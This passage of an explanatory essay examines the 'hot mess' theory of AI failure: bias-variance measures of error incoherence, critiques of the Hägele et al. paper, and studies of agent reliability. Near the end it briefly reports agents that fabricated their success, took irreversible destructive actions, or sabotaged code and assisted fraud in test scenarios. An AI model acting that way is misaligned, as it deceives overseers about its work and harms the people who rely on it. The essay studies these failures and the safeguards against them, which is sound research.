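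He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was true among living creatures, organisations and AI models.

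Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed. He also raised the objection that complex behaviour may just be harder to understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain less of what it does.

The wording of his question adds to the doubt, because it combined how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity undermines itself. For example, a woman with a job, three children and a boat has too many goals to summarise easily, but she may pursue all of them without undermining herself.

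Both forecasts could be partly right. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 90% of its 10 units of ability has 9 effective units, while one that coherently applies only 30% of its 100 units has 30. The second agent is less coherent but more powerful, and it has more to gain from becoming more coherent.

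### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure coherence in AI models directly. They did the research in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They had each model attempt the same task many times, then divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual attempts spread around that average. For squared errors,

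error = bias² + variance

and error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two systems answer the same four yes-or-no questions many times. System A always gets the first three right and the fourth wrong. System B gets each question right 75% of the time, at random. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a question with success rate p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p).

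| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each question | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Average error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average squared bias | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.75 |

Both systems are wrong a quarter of the time. All of A's error is bias, while three-quarters of B's is variance.

Hägele and colleagues used this formula for programming tasks, where code the model writes either passes or fails each automated test. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a related formula that also accounts for which wrong options the model favours.

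### Long reasoning, hard questions and large models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. All these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could measure its length. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

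The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' errors on the questions where they reasoned longest and the software problems where they took the most actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had higher error incoherence than the shorter half, although the two were about equally accurate.

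Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made them more accurate and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is apparently a worse sign for coherence when an attempt happens to run long than when the user asked for more thought.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

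The team also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about bad goals that developers mistakenly train into a system, since it could pursue those consistently.

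### Is this what "incoherent" means?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost perfect at its task but counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

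For a single pass-or-fail task with success rate p, error incoherence is variance divided by error, or p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A chess program that wins 99.9% of its games and loses the rest unpredictably therefore has an error incoherence of 0.999, even though its play is clearly aimed at winning.

A co-author of the paper replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the team's summary now describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. We can still use the measure to test whether a model fails in the same way each time it fails, which is a narrower question than the survey's.

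RobertM also argues that the paper overstated its results on model size, because coherence stayed the same or improved in most experiments as models grew. This seems fair for language models. The paper highlights three comparisons to show that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent, but one is the 2023 survey and another is the experiment with small networks. RobertM points out that the smallest networks were biased because they lacked ability, which tells us little about capable systems with the wrong goal.

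The finding about length is more robust, because comparing attempts at the same question controls for how hard that question is. But it has more than one possible explanation. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short chain would, whichever model produces it.

Length may also result from failure. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failed attempts go wrong early and then continue at length, with later steps that are consistent with the first mistake. The link between length and accuracy also varies between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 got 93% of maths problems right in attempts of moderate length, but 44% in the longest tenth of its attempts. A Qwen3 model got 84% right in its longest tenth, close to its best.

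A more basic limitation is that error incoherence depends on which objective we score. Suppose we score the fund manager's neglected garden every summer. It does well in wet years and badly in dry ones, so much of the error is variance, even though the manager pursues money with perfect consistency. Likewise, an AI agent that always tries to finish quickly could break software in a different way each time. So high error incoherence on our objective doesn't show that an agent has no steady objective of its own.

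### Later tests of reasoning and size

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, with their reasoning mode on and off. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. On four-option science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model.

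Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Reasoning may make errors more alike in general but less alike when it is unusually long.

In other tests, larger models were more consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 on reworded questions and found that larger models gave steadier answers, though even those in reasoning mode often changed their answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on science questions. As model size increased, errors that varied between attempts fell sharply, while errors that were the same every time held steady or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total in larger models, which matches Hägele and colleagues' results on easy questions but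 not on hard ones.

### Agents on long tasks

Critics of the hot mess theory can point to the growing length of the tasks that agents complete, since an agent that kept undermining itself would never finish a long one. The research organisation METR tracks this growth in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks coding agents complete unsupervised doubles about twice a year.

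An agent that can finish a task may not finish it every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that attempted each computer task in a set ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% on all ten attempts. So on about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted a set of research and customer-service tasks five times. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on four of its five attempts at a task scores only 0.36.

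Consistency scores stayed low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to do a task. Unlike error incoherence, this score also counts consistent success, and a weak model can score well by failing every time.

Some long runs fail gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found, in 11 model families, that capable agents drift from the sequence of steps that usually works. Others fail more dramatically. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The best runs beat the human baseline, but results varied more than a person's would. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to how full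 the model's working memory was.

There is also evidence that AI systems repeat the same failures. De la Gueronniere (2026), in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, reports on more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on business tasks set by the data company Toloka. The best model finished about half the tasks reliably, and the same failures recurred across runs and models. *The Consistency Trap* summarises a March 2026 study in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet tried to fix software bugs. 71% of its failures were identical across all five attempts. Llama 3.1 70B, which succeeded on only about 4% of attempts, failed less consistently. That study covered 150 runs by three models, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

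Some failures look purposeful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These are case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are compared with random ones.

The evidence doesn't support either forecast as a general law. Agents can now do much longer tasks, but their consistency from one attempt to the next has improved more slowly, and whether their errors repeat depends on the model and the task.

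### Guarding against each kind of failure

People who rely on an AI agent need to know which kind of failure to expect, because a remedy for one may not help with the other. Suppose we ask both systems every question three times and take the majority answer. System B's error rate falls from 25% to about 16%, or to about 5% with nine attempts. System A's stays at 25% because it gives the same wrong answer to the fourth question every time. Althoubi's results suggest that people should be especially careful about treating agreement between a reasoning model's answers as a sign that they are right.

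Repeating a task and averaging the results is also of little use when an agent acts in the world, because the first attempt may do something that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

System A's failures are easy to predict once we have seen them. We can send the fourth question to a person and leave the rest to the system. Sometimes we can predict a systematic failure before it happens, as with the neglected good that an optimiser runs down to zero. With System B, we can estimate how often it will fail but not when, so we need safeguards on every task, such as backups, limited permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

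Testing is better at revealing random failures than systematic ones. A random fault that affects 1% of tasks has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tests, whichever tasks the testers choose. A systematic fault that needs a particular trigger won't appear unless the tests include it. For a similar reason, Sohl-Dickstein thinks that incoherent AI is less likely to take people by surprise. A coherent agent with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the error in its goal mattered.

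Testers can also miss failures that their scores don't cover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found irreversible, destructive actions in some runs that counted as solved. It also found that some agents fabricated their success.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes two experiments to find out why an agent failed. The first repeats the task with the crucial information inserted just before the decision. If the agent now chooses well, it had probably lost track of something it knew. The second prompts the agent to look for more information before it acts. If that prevents the harm, the agent had failed to check. The post attributes any failures that remain in both experiments to the agent's values, although some could come from a lack of ability instead. Its author expects few such failures but has not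 run the experiments.
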